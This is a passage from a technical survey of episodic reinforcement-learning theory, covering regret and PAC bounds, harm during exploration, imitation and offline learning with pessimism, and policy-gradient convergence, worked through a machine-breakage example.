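All of these upper bounds exceed the lower bound by powers of $\log K$. Zamir and colleagues list the factor as $\log K$ for UCBVI and $(\log K)^{2.5}$ for the version of MVP without burn-in. At a million episodes, these factors are about 14 and 700.

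The logarithms come from the bonus. A bonus that must cover the error in every state, at every step and in every episode at once needs a factor $\ell$ of about $\log K$, and it keeps that factor however much data the learner has. In October 2026 Zamir and colleagues replaced it with one that shrinks as data accumulate. The main part of their bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha v}{n}\,\max\Big\{1,\ \log\frac{B}{nv}\Big\}}, \qquad B = \frac{HK}{SA},$$

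where $n$ is the number of visits, $v$ a cautious estimate of the variance and $\alpha$ a constant. The logarithmic factor falls to 1 once $n$ reaches about $B/v$. The idea comes from MOSS, a 2009 algorithm for choosing repeatedly among slot machines.

These smaller bonuses no longer keep every estimate above the true value, so the usual induction fails. Zamir and colleagues limit how far the estimates can fall below it. A shortfall at step $h+1$ passes back to step $h$ multiplied by at most $1 + 1/(4H)$, and over the whole episode these factors multiply to less than 2. The total shortfall is then at most about twice the sum of the new shortfalls at each step, weighted by the occupancies of the best policy in the real process. Because those occupancies do not depend on the data, it is enough to bound the average shortfall for each state, action and step separately, which avoids the logarithm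 that a simultaneous guarantee would introduce.

Larger bonuses cost regret through needless exploration, and smaller ones through underrated actions. The choice of $B$ balances the two losses, and the expected regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A(\log K)^2.$$

This is the first upper bound whose leading term matches the lower bound up to a constant. According to the paper, OpenAI's ChatGPT models helped remove a factor of $\log H$ and a factor of $\log S$. In the machine example, ignoring constants, the leading term exceeds the other term only after about 300 million episodes, so the result answers a theoretical question more than it helps with planning experiments.

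### Bounds for easier problems

The lower bound describes the hardest process of a given size. If the best action is clearly better than the others, regret can grow with $\log K$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. The gap of an action is $V_h^{*}(s) - Q_h^{*}(s,a)$, the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved that an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most about

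$$\Big( \sum_{(s,a)\ \text{never optimal}} \frac{H^3}{\mathrm{gap}(s,a)} + \frac{H^3\,|\mathcal{Z}|}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}} \Big) \log\frac{SAHK}{\delta},$$

plus a burn-in term. Here $\mathrm{gap}(s,a)$ is the smallest gap over the steps, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of state–action pairs that are optimal at some step, and $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$ is the smallest gap above zero.

For a working machine, the gap of the worse action is 0.208, 0.088, 0.04, 0.2 and 0.4 at steps 1 to 5. Running and sparing are each optimal at some step, so the sum has no terms and the smallest gap, 0.04, determines the bound. The bound is 12,500 times a logarithm. Even without constants and the burn-in, it falls below the worst-case rate $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ only after more than a billion episodes. Simchowitz and Jamieson also prove that the optimistic algorithms of the time cannot avoid a term that depends on the smallest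 gap.

*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to explore from the choice of how to explore. Before each episode, the learner randomly draws a model that fits the data, with likelier models drawn more often. If the best policy for the drawn model is also optimal in the estimated model, the learner follows the estimated model. Otherwise it spends the episode on a fixed exploration policy.

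The expected number of episodes in which the algorithm follows the estimated model and is wrong stays finite, so the regret comes almost entirely from exploration and grows with $\log K$. The proof assumes that the best policy is unique. The constant in front of the logarithm depends on the exploration policy, and nobody has found a practical algorithm that achieves the best possible constant.

### Regret that does not grow with the horizon

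When the process is time-homogeneous and the total reward is at most 1, regret need not depend on $H$. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that it must grow as a power of $H$, according to *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022). By 2021 others had reduced the dependence to a logarithm, or removed it but introduced exponential growth in $S$. Zhang, Ji and Du gave the first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret does not depend on $H$, with regret of order $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues reduced the leading term to $\sqrt{SAK}$, though their bound also has the large second term described earlier.

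That rate matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, whose episodes last a single step. For large $K$, planning over many steps adds only logarithmic factors to the worst-case regret, as long as the transition and reward rules are the same at every step and the maximum total reward per episode is fixed.

The last logarithm of $H$ comes from terms $1/N$ in the proof, where $N$ is the number of visits so far to a state and action. These terms add up to the logarithm of the total number of visits, which can be as large as $KH$. When $H = 2^K$, this logarithm is about $K$, and the bound is useless. Zhang, Ji and Du removed the dependence on $H$ partly by having the learner collect enough early visits to each state and action that later visits multiply the count by a factor that does not depend on $H$.

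The other difficulty is that the same transition estimates must be accurate for $H$ different value functions. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that the best value of a state never rises as fewer steps remain. If every value is rounded down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, the list of $S$ values can change at most $S/\varepsilon$ times, however long the episode lasts.

### From regret to a PAC guarantee

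A regret bound covers all $K$ policies together and does not promise that the last one is good, since the learner may still be exploring. To get a single policy, choose one of the $K$ at random. Its expected loss is the expected regret divided by $K$. If the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{loss} > \varepsilon) \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{K}},$$

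so $K = H^3SA/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ episodes are enough for a PAC guarantee.

The machine example has $H = 5$, $S = 2$ and $A = 2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and constants ignored,

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{125 \times 2 \times 2}{0.01} = 50{,}000$$

episodes bring the average loss down to 0.1. Reaching a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% probability would take 20 million episodes by the formula above. Zamir and colleagues use a cheaper method, which is to repeat the learning and test the results. A run of 200,000 episodes has an average loss of 0.05, so a policy drawn from it is within 0.1 of the best at least half the time. Five runs produce at least one such policy with probability of about 97%, for a total of a million episodes plus those needed to compare the five policies.

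The constants in a regret bound also matter. With the published constants and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for the simpler version of UCBVI falls below the trivial limit $HK$ only after about 16 million episodes.

An engineer who knew that only the breakage rate was unknown, and that it was the same at every step, would need far less data. The policy of sparing twice and then running three times is optimal for any rate between 15.7% and 22.5%. About 1,000 runs would put the estimate in that range with about 98% probability. The general bound is much larger because it must cover every process with two states, two actions and five steps.

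### Uniform-PAC bounds and certificates

An ordinary PAC guarantee fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance, and a learner that meets it may keep losing $\varepsilon$ in every later episode. Steier describes a stronger guarantee, called uniform-PAC. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\varepsilon$ at once, at most $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ episodes have a loss above $\varepsilon$.

Such a guarantee also limits regret. The total loss equals the number of episodes with a loss above $\varepsilon$, integrated over $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $H$. That number is at most $K$ and at most $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$. If $N(\varepsilon,\delta) = C/\varepsilon^2$, then

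$$\text{Regret}(K) \le \int_0^H \min\Big\{K, \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\,d\varepsilon \le 2\sqrt{CK},$$

and $C = H^3SA$ gives back the rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

These bounds limit the number of poor episodes but do not identify them. A policy certificate is an upper limit, computed from the data so far, on the loss of the policy used in a particular episode. One way to obtain it is to run a second backward induction for the chosen policy, subtracting the bonuses to get a low estimate of its value. If the optimistic estimate of the best value is 3.9 and the low estimate for the chosen policy is 3.5, the policy loses at most 0.4. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the required tolerance. The certificate depends on the same assumptions as the regret bound and also limits only expected loss.

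### Harm during learning

A thousand runs would be enough to determine the breakage rate, but they would also break about 200 machines. No algorithm can learn the rate from records in which the machine was always spared.

Optimism makes the early episodes riskier. The bonus depends on how little the learner knows about an action, so an action that might be disastrous gets the same bonus as an equally unfamiliar one that might be harmless but unrewarding. If a hospital robot has never driven towards the stairs, its learning algorithm initially scores that action as if it led to the best possible future.

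Regret also measures lost reward, and not damage. Over 50,000 episodes the best policy breaks about 24,400 machines with no regret at all.

A learner with sublinear regret can also keep having bad episodes forever. Suppose it follows the best policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it runs the machine at every step. Its regret after $K$ episodes is about $0.28\sqrt{K}$, well within the bounds above, and its average loss tends to zero.

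Some of this repetition is unavoidable. Suppose the learner estimates each step separately. Running the machine would be the better action at step 1 if the breakage rate there were below 13.2%, and the learner can rule out such a rate only by running the machine at that step. The argument behind the lower bound that Boone and colleagues use implies that any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $K$, in every such process, must run the machine at step 1 at least about $55 \ln K$ times as $K$ grows. This amounts to about 380 more runs at step 1, and 76 more broken machines, between the millionth and the billionth episode.

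A learner that pools data across steps does not face this requirement, because the best policy runs the machine later in the episode anyway and keeps supplying the data. A uniform-PAC learner can also stop, but only if it accepts a probability $\delta$ of settling on the wrong policy. A designer who needs to cap the number of machines broken during learning must add the cap as a separate constraint, which the section on safety limits covers.

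## Learning from recorded data: demonstrations and logs

A learner that works only from recorded data doesn't risk breaking machines by trying actions on them. Imitation learning copies an expert's recorded demonstrations and doesn't need to know the reward. Offline reinforcement learning uses logs of decisions made by people or programs, who need not be experts, to plan a policy that may do better than theirs. Neither kind of learner can try an action to see what happens, so both have to cope with states and actions that are missing from the records.

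### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Suppose the expert $\pi^E$ is deterministic. Let $e_h$ be the probability that the clone $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert at step $h$, in states that the expert visits at that step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $e_h$ over the steps.

Until its first mistake the clone follows the expert's path, so the first mistake falls at step $h$ with probability at most $e_h$. After that the clone may be in states that no demonstration covers. At worst it earns nothing more, which costs at most $H-h+1$. Adding up the steps gives

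$$V_1^{\pi^E}(\rho) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \le \sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h\,(H-h+1) \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published a bound of this form in 2010.

Suppose an expert earns 1 per step for 100 steps, and a clone has an error rate of 1%. If a single mistake ends all earning, the clone collects $0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{100} = 62.8$ and loses about 37 units. If it can recover from each mistake at once, losing only one step's reward, it loses about 1 in total. The quadratic growth of the loss with the number of steps is easiest to see at lower error rates. At 0.1%, the clone that cannot recover loses 4.9 units in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200.

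### Asking the expert

DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects data on the states that follow a mistake. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner adds these labels to its data, retrains and repeats.

How much this helps depends on the recoverability parameter,

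$$\mu = \max_{h,s,a}\Big( Q_h^{\pi^E}\big(s,\pi_h^E(s)\big) - Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a) \Big),$$

the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. By the performance-difference lemma, a learner that disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states it visits itself loses at most $\mu\varepsilon H$. In the 100-step task, $\mu$ is 1 if the learner can repair mistakes at once and 100 if it cannot repair them at all.

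Damage can be irreversible even when $\mu$ is small. In the machine example, a broken machine stays broken, but $\mu$ is only 0.4 for an expert who follows the best policy. Running the machine at step 1 breaks it in one episode out of five, but the average cost is only 0.208. DAgger also needs an expert on call, and it lets an imperfect policy act in the real system.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* whether a better algorithm could avoid the factor $H^2$. They studied processes in which the learner must learn the expert's action separately for each state and step. With $n$ demonstrations, the clone errs only in states that no demonstration visited at that step. If the expert visits a given state at a given step with probability $p$, all $n$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The product $p(1-p)^n$ is at most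 $1/(en)$, so summing over the $S$ states gives an error rate at most of order $S/n$ and a loss at most of order $SH^2/n$. The number of actions does not matter, because seeing a deterministic expert act once in a state at a given step is enough to learn its action there.

They proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during $n$ episodes of its own. In an unvisited state, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better by copying the expert in visited states and, elsewhere, choosing the policy whose occupancies best match the demonstrations. Its loss is at most of order $SH^{3/2}/n$.

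### Logarithmic loss and shared policies

The factor $H^2$ comes partly from counting mistakes step by step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead count the episodes that contain at least one mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whether the clone or the expert chooses the actions, because their paths coincide until the first departure. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the clone's expected total reward is at most $pR$ below the expert's.

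Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and picks one that matches every recorded action. A policy that departs from the expert in a fraction $p$ of episodes escapes detection in $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy with $p > \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ therefore fails to match some recorded action, and the loss is at most

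$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon does not appear. This argument breaks down if the learner matches the records only approximately, because counting the remaining mistakes brings back a factor of $H$. Foster and colleagues avoid this by using the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models on text:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}.$$

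Maximum likelihood selects the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. A bound of the same form holds with a constant of 8, and imperfect optimisation adds an error that does not grow with $H$.

Whether $H$ enters the bound then depends on the scale of the rewards and the size of $\Pi$. If each step has its own set of policies $\Pi_h$, the logarithm of the total number of policies is up to $H$ times as large as for one step.

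| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |
| Reward up to 1 per step | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |

The bottom right cell agrees with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. The hospital robot has $4^{500}$ deterministic stationary policies and $4^{100{,}000}$ step-dependent ones. Ignoring constants, a loss of at most 2 units out of 200 requires about 70,000 demonstrations for stationary policies and 14 million for step-dependent ones. A shared policy can still depend on the step. For example, the rule "spare until $k$ steps remain, then run" allows only 201 policies in a 200-step task.

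Foster and colleagues also prove that, for deterministic experts and shared policies, questioning the expert cannot improve the rate in general. In their example with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu = 1$, every algorithm's loss is at least a constant times $H/n$. DAgger keeps an advantage when the steps have separate policies, because its bound has $\mu$ in place of $R$. When the expert randomises, the loss in general falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

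In the paper's experiments, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps and rewards were scaled so that the expert averaged 1. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the clone's loss barely changed with the horizon. On the Atari game BeamRider, the loss fell slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. The loss rose with the horizon in a text-generation task where a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. The paper attributes this rise to the task becoming harder, and the expert network's weights did grow with $H$.

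These results fit the theory, but the experiments do not test all of it. The clone had the same network architecture as the expert, so the assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert held by design. On Walker2d, the older squared-error loss did about as well as the logarithmic loss.

### Where cloning still fails

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert, the logarithmic loss produces a model whose output gets worse as the horizon $H$ grows.

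Continuous actions cause a different difficulty because a clone cannot reproduce a value such as a motor torque exactly, as it often can a choice between two buttons. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a smooth deterministic clone can make errors in operation that are exponentially larger in $H$ than its errors on the demonstrations, even in smooth systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast.

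Their proof uses two systems, each with an expert who keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations do not show which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert, and any clone that imitates well destabilises one of the systems. Simchowitz and colleagues find that the problem is less severe if the clone commits to several actions at a time, if it samples actions from a generative model, or if the demonstrations cover a wide spread of states. If the system may be unstable, no method that uses only expert records avoids the exponential growth in the worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, so many practical systems may be easier.

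*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains intuitively why the horizon may matter here: a clone that fits the demonstrations well is only known to be accurate near the expert's paths.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply to Foster and colleagues. It assumes that the expert takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and that the learner wants to match the expert without these errors. A state that the error-free expert reaches only through a long run of correct actions almost never appears in the demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. Over 100 steps, this factor is only 2.8 if the expert errs 1% of the time, but about 46,000 at 10%.

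If the learner can query the noisy expert in the states the learner itself visits, the requirement falls to a polynomial in $H$. The learner can reach the late states by following its best guess of the noise-free policy, and the expert's answers there are still mostly right. For language models, this corresponds to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores each token. When Sriraman and colleagues corrupted 20% of the teacher's steps in an addition task, a student trained this way did much better than a clone. When they corrupted none, it did about as well as the clone. The pattern was the same on school mathematics problems, but the noise came from a sampling temperature of 4, which is much higher than a developer would normally choose.

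All these guarantees also assume a single agent. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that in games with several players, a policy can match the experts' occupancies exactly and still be easy for an opponent to exploit.

### Coverage in logs

Logs differ from demonstrations in that the learner has no reason to trust the actions in them. Suppose they contain $K$ independent episodes of some behaviour policy $b$, and that the learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. The coverage coefficient is the ratio of occupancies from the section on single-step errors, taken for the best policy:

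$$C^{*} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)}{d_h^{b}(s,a)}, \qquad \text{where } 0/0 \text{ counts as } 0.$$

$C^{*}$ equals 1 if the logs come from the best policy. In the machine example, it is about 2.5 if the operators chose between running and sparing the machine by tossing a coin, and still about 50 if they ran it only 2% of the time. If the operators never spared the machine, $C^{*}$ is infinite.

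Early theory required this kind of ratio to be finite for every policy, so the logs had to cover every state and action that any policy could reach. According to Chen and colleagues, work from around 2021 onwards required it to be finite only for the best policy.

### Pessimism

Estimating the transition probabilities from the logs and then running backward induction can choose the wrong action when the logs contain few records of some action. Suppose the logs are ample except that the operators ran the machine at step 1 only once. The machine had a 0.8 probability of surviving that run, and if it did, the estimated breakage rate for that step is zero. Backward induction then values running at $1 + 3.04 = 4.04$ and sparing at 3.64, so it chooses running, whose true value is only 3.432. Adding a million records of sparing would not correct the mistake. A learner that could experiment would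 discover it by running the machine a few more times.

Chen and colleagues give an even simpler example with one state and two actions. The actions' rewards average 1 and 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1, and the logs contain the worse action only once. The planner still picks the worse action about 16% of the time, however often the better one appears. Here $C^{*}$ is almost 1, so a planner that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates can choose badly even when coverage is good.

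The remedy is to subtract a penalty where an exploring learner would add a bonus. Starting from $\underline V_{H+1} = 0$, the planner computes

$$\underline Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') - b_h(s,a),\; 0 \Big\}, \qquad \underline V_h(s) = \max_a \underline Q_h(s,a),$$

and takes the action with the highest $\underline Q_h$. The penalty $b_h$ has the same form as the bonus in UCBVI. With the simple version and constants of 1, a single record of running carries a penalty of 5, which reduces its value to 0. With 10,000 records of sparing, the penalty is only 0.05, and the planner spares the machine.

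If every penalty exceeds the estimation error it stands for, $\underline V_1$ is a lower limit on the true value of the resulting policy $\hat\pi$. Substituting one Bellman equation into the next, as in the proof of the simulation lemma, then gives

$$V_1^{*}(\rho) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(\rho) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} b_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The expectation follows the best policy, so large penalties elsewhere do no harm. This is why the logs need to cover only that policy.

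The sample size follows from the same step as in the regret bound. The logs contain about $K d_h^{b}(s,a)$ records of each state and action at step $h$, which is at least $K d_h^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)/C^{*}$. With variance-based penalties, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their sum to about $\sqrt{H^3SC^{*}/K}$. A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about

$$K = \frac{H^3SC^{*}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

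episodes, up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues report that this rate is optimal for step-dependent processes and holds at every accuracy, with no burn-in. They credit the proof to a 2024 paper by Li and co-authors. A version of Q-learning with simple penalties needs no model, but its guarantee requires $H^2$ times as many episodes, a factor of 40,000 for a 200-step task.

The sample size formula for learning from logs is the one for trial and error with the coefficient $C^{*}$ in place of the number of actions $A$. For the machine with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives about 62,000 episodes if the operators chose actions by tossing a coin, or 1.25 million if they ran the machine 2% of the time. A similar calculation gives about 50,000 episodes for a learner that can experiment.

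If $C^{*}$ is infinite, the planner is not guaranteed to approach the optimum, but the inequality above still holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^{*}$. The planner therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the logs cover thoroughly. Given enough logs from operators who always ran the machine, it would earn about 3.36, because those logs contain no evidence that sparing is better.

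### Choosing between the two

Imitation needs much less data when the demonstrator is good. If an expert follows the best policy for the machine, five demonstrations show the right action at every step with probability 99.4%, and about 2.4 machines break on average during them. The learner doesn't have to estimate the breakage rate. For the hospital robot, keeping the loss to 2 units takes about 14 million demonstrations under the step-dependent bound. Pessimistic planning takes about a billion episodes for the same loss, even with $C^{*} = 1$, because its error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

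But a clone does no better than its demonstrator. A perfect copy of the coin-tossing operators earns 3.28 no matter how many records it has, while pessimistic planning from the same logs approaches 3.64. Offline reinforcement learning is therefore better for logs of mixed quality, provided the logs include the good actions and the designer can state the reward.

Imitation also gives a guarantee about harms that nobody recorded. The clone does what a deterministic expert would have done in all but a fraction $p$ of episodes, so its breakage rate exceeds the expert's by at most $p$. An offline planner limits only the harms that its reward measures. If cautious operators had a rule of sparing the machine for four steps, but their logs contained enough records of other choices, the planner would raise the breakage rate from 20% to 48.8% to gain 0.24 units of reward.

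Both methods can fail if the demonstrator acted on information that the records omit. Suppose operators left the machine idle whenever it sounded rough. A log without sound would contain only runs of healthy machines, so the planner would underestimate the risk of running a rough one. A policy cloned from that log would lack the information needed to decide when to leave the machine idle.

The designer cannot calculate $C^{*}$ directly, because it depends on the unknown best policy. Steier recommends estimating coverage from the data before trying to improve on the existing policy. Where coverage is poor, he advises reporting only a range for the new policy's value and not deploying it until more data arrive. The designer can also compare the lower limit $\underline V_1(\rho)$ with the average return in the logs. If the limit is higher by more than sampling error, the new policy is very likely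 an improvement, even if nobody knows how far it is from the best. If it is not, and an expert is available, asking what the expert would do in the states that the new policy reaches may be more useful than collecting more of the same logs.

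## When policy-gradient training converges

Backward induction stores a value for every state, which is impossible for a language model. Developers instead give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. They repeatedly change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta) = V_1^{\pi_\theta}(\rho)$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. Methods that do this, including PPO, are called policy-gradient methods.

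### The gradient over a finite horizon

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on $\theta$. The gradient of the logarithm of that product is therefore the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)$ over the steps. Multiplying it by the return and averaging over episodes gives $\nabla J$. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so those terms average to zero, which leaves the finite-horizon policy-gradient theorem:

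$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)\, Q_h^{\pi_\theta}(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023), in *Beyond Stationarity*, prove this version and apply it to tabular softmax policies. These have a separate score $\theta_h(s,a)$ for each state, action and step, and choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_h(s,a)}$. For them the theorem becomes

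$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_h(s,a)} = d_h^{\pi}(s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s)\,A_h^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$. A score rises if its action has a positive advantage, but it rises slowly if the policy rarely reaches the state or rarely takes the action.

The values $Q_h^{\pi}$ depend on how the policy currently behaves at all later steps, and early in training it behaves poorly. Suppose the operator in the machine example can also leave the machine idle, which earns nothing and never breaks it. The best policy is still to spare the machine twice and then run it. A new learner picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3. The table gives the value of running minus the value of sparing.

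| Step | If later actions are random | If later actions are optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.014 | −0.208 |
| 2 | +0.101 | −0.088 |
| 3 | +0.194 | +0.040 |
| 4 | +0.293 | +0.200 |
| 5 | +0.400 | +0.400 |

At steps 1 and 2, the first updates wrongly favour running over sparing. A learner that idles a third of the time earns little from a working machine later, so breaking it seems to lose little. The signal becomes correct once the policy at later steps improves, but the learner then has to undo its earlier updates. In the original example without idling, a working machine is worth at least 2.4 at step 2 whatever happens afterwards, so the signal at step 1 starts out too weak but always has the right sign.

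### Where training can stop

Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum of a concave function because the function is flat only there. Expected return is not concave in the softmax scores. At step 5, an operator who runs the machine with probability $p$ and otherwise spares it earns $0.6 + 0.4p$ on average. The slope with respect to the score for running is $0.4p(1-p)$, which is 0.1 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0004 at $p = 0.001$. A small gradient can mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely takes the right action.

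A convergence theorem may concern any of three end points. The weakest is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A policy that spares the machine with probability 99.99% at every step has a gradient of length about 0.00007, small enough to pass almost any test for a stationary point, yet it earns 0.64 less than the best policy.

A stronger result is convergence to the best policy in the class that the parameters can express. If the parameters allow only one probability of running, shared by all five steps, gradient ascent ends at always running. This is the best stationary policy, but it earns 3.36 instead of 3.64.

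*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a condition under which every stationary point is optimal. The condition is that the policy class is closed under policy improvement, meaning that for every policy in the class, the class also contains the policy that acts greedily on that policy's action values. The class of all policies meets this condition, but the class with one shared probability does not, because the greedy response to always running the machine is to spare it at first and run it later.

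### From smoothness to a global rate

For softmax policies, the proof of convergence to the optimum combines two inequalities. The first is smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Klein and colleagues show that, with rewards up to 1 per step, the gradient changes by at most $2H^2$ times the distance the parameters move. An update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\nabla J$ with $\eta \le 1/(2H^2)$ therefore raises $J$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2$.

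The other inequality, gradient domination, rules out a small gradient far from the optimum unless some best action has become rare or some important state hard to reach:

$$\|\nabla J\| \ \ge\ \frac{c}{M\sqrt{SH}}\,\big(J^{*} - J(\theta)\big), \qquad c = \min_{h,s}\pi_h(a^{*} \mid s), \qquad M = \max_{h,s}\frac{d_h^{\pi^{*}}(s)}{d_h^{\pi}(s)}.$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the best action in each state and step, and $M$ is the distribution-mismatch factor. The proof of the inequality uses only the $SH$ partial derivatives for the best actions. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the Euclidean norm of the vector of these derivatives is at least the sum of their absolute values divided by $\sqrt{SH}$. Replacing the learner's state probabilities with those of the best policy weakens the bound by at most a factor of $M$. The remaining sum is the sum of advantages in the performance-difference lemma, which equals the gap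 $J^{*} - J$.

Let $g_n$ be the gap after $n$ updates and $b = c/(M\sqrt{SH})$, with the worst values of $c$ and $M$ that occur during training. Together the inequalities give $g_{n+1} \le g_n - \tfrac{\eta b^2}{2} g_n^2$, so $1/g_n$ grows by at least $\eta b^2/2$ per update and $g_n \le 2/(\eta b^2 n)$. A gap of $\varepsilon$ then takes at most

$$\frac{4SH^3M^2}{c^2\varepsilon}$$

updates. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had proved a rate of $1/n$ for discounted processes.

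Klein and colleagues assume that every state has a positive starting probability so that they can replace $M$ with $HD$. The factor $D$ is the largest ratio of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to that state's starting probability. Their published count for training all steps at once is then of order $SH^5D^2/(c^2\varepsilon)$.

That replacement is not valid in general, because it pools visits from different steps. Suppose episodes in the 20-step combination lock start equally often at every position. Then $HD$ is at most a few hundred. But an agent that starts at the first position and acts at random reaches the last one at step 20 with probability $2^{-19}$, so $M$ is about 500,000. Episodes that start at later positions do not help, because they train the scores of earlier steps. The $H^5$ rate therefore requires the further assumption that, at each step, the learner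 keeps reaching the states that the best policy reaches at that step.

The constant $c$ can also be tiny. Klein and colleagues prove that it stays above zero but give no explicit lower limit for simultaneous training, and it may shrink as $H$ grows. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a discounted process on which training is extremely slow, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. *Structure Matters* (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the number of updates as $S$ raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon. Backward induction on the same process needs only $S$ rounds.

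### Training backwards from the last step

Klein and colleagues propose to train the last step first, freeze it, train the step before it, and so on. Each stage is then a one-step problem with fixed action values. If every action starts out equally likely, $c$ never falls below $1/A$. Step $h$ needs

$$\frac{4A^2H(H-h+1)}{\varepsilon\,\min_s \mu_h(s)}$$

updates, where $\mu_h$ is the distribution of states in which training at step $h$ begins. One factor of $H$ comes from smoothness, another from limiting the error at each step to $\varepsilon/H$, and the third from adding up the steps, so the total grows as $H^3$.

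For the original machine example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a working machine at the start of each stage, this bound is 12,000 updates in total, ranging from 800 for step 5 to 4,000 for step 1. The published bound for simultaneous training is at least 2.5 million updates, even if $c$ stays at 1/2. Both are upper limits, so the actual numbers of updates may differ by a different ratio.

The paper's example is a five-throw version of the dice game from the first section. With exact gradients, the error fell as $1/n$ for both methods, but backward training reached a given accuracy with fewer gradient computations. However, the full policy becomes good only when backward training reaches the first throw, so stopping early can leave a poor policy.

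Backward training also requires a way to start from suitable states at every step. A simulator may allow this. If not, Klein and colleagues suggest reaching the states with random actions, but in the combination lock, random actions make $\mu_{20}$ about one in 500,000 at the last position. Backward training removes the misleading signals from untrained later steps, but it doesn't solve exploration.

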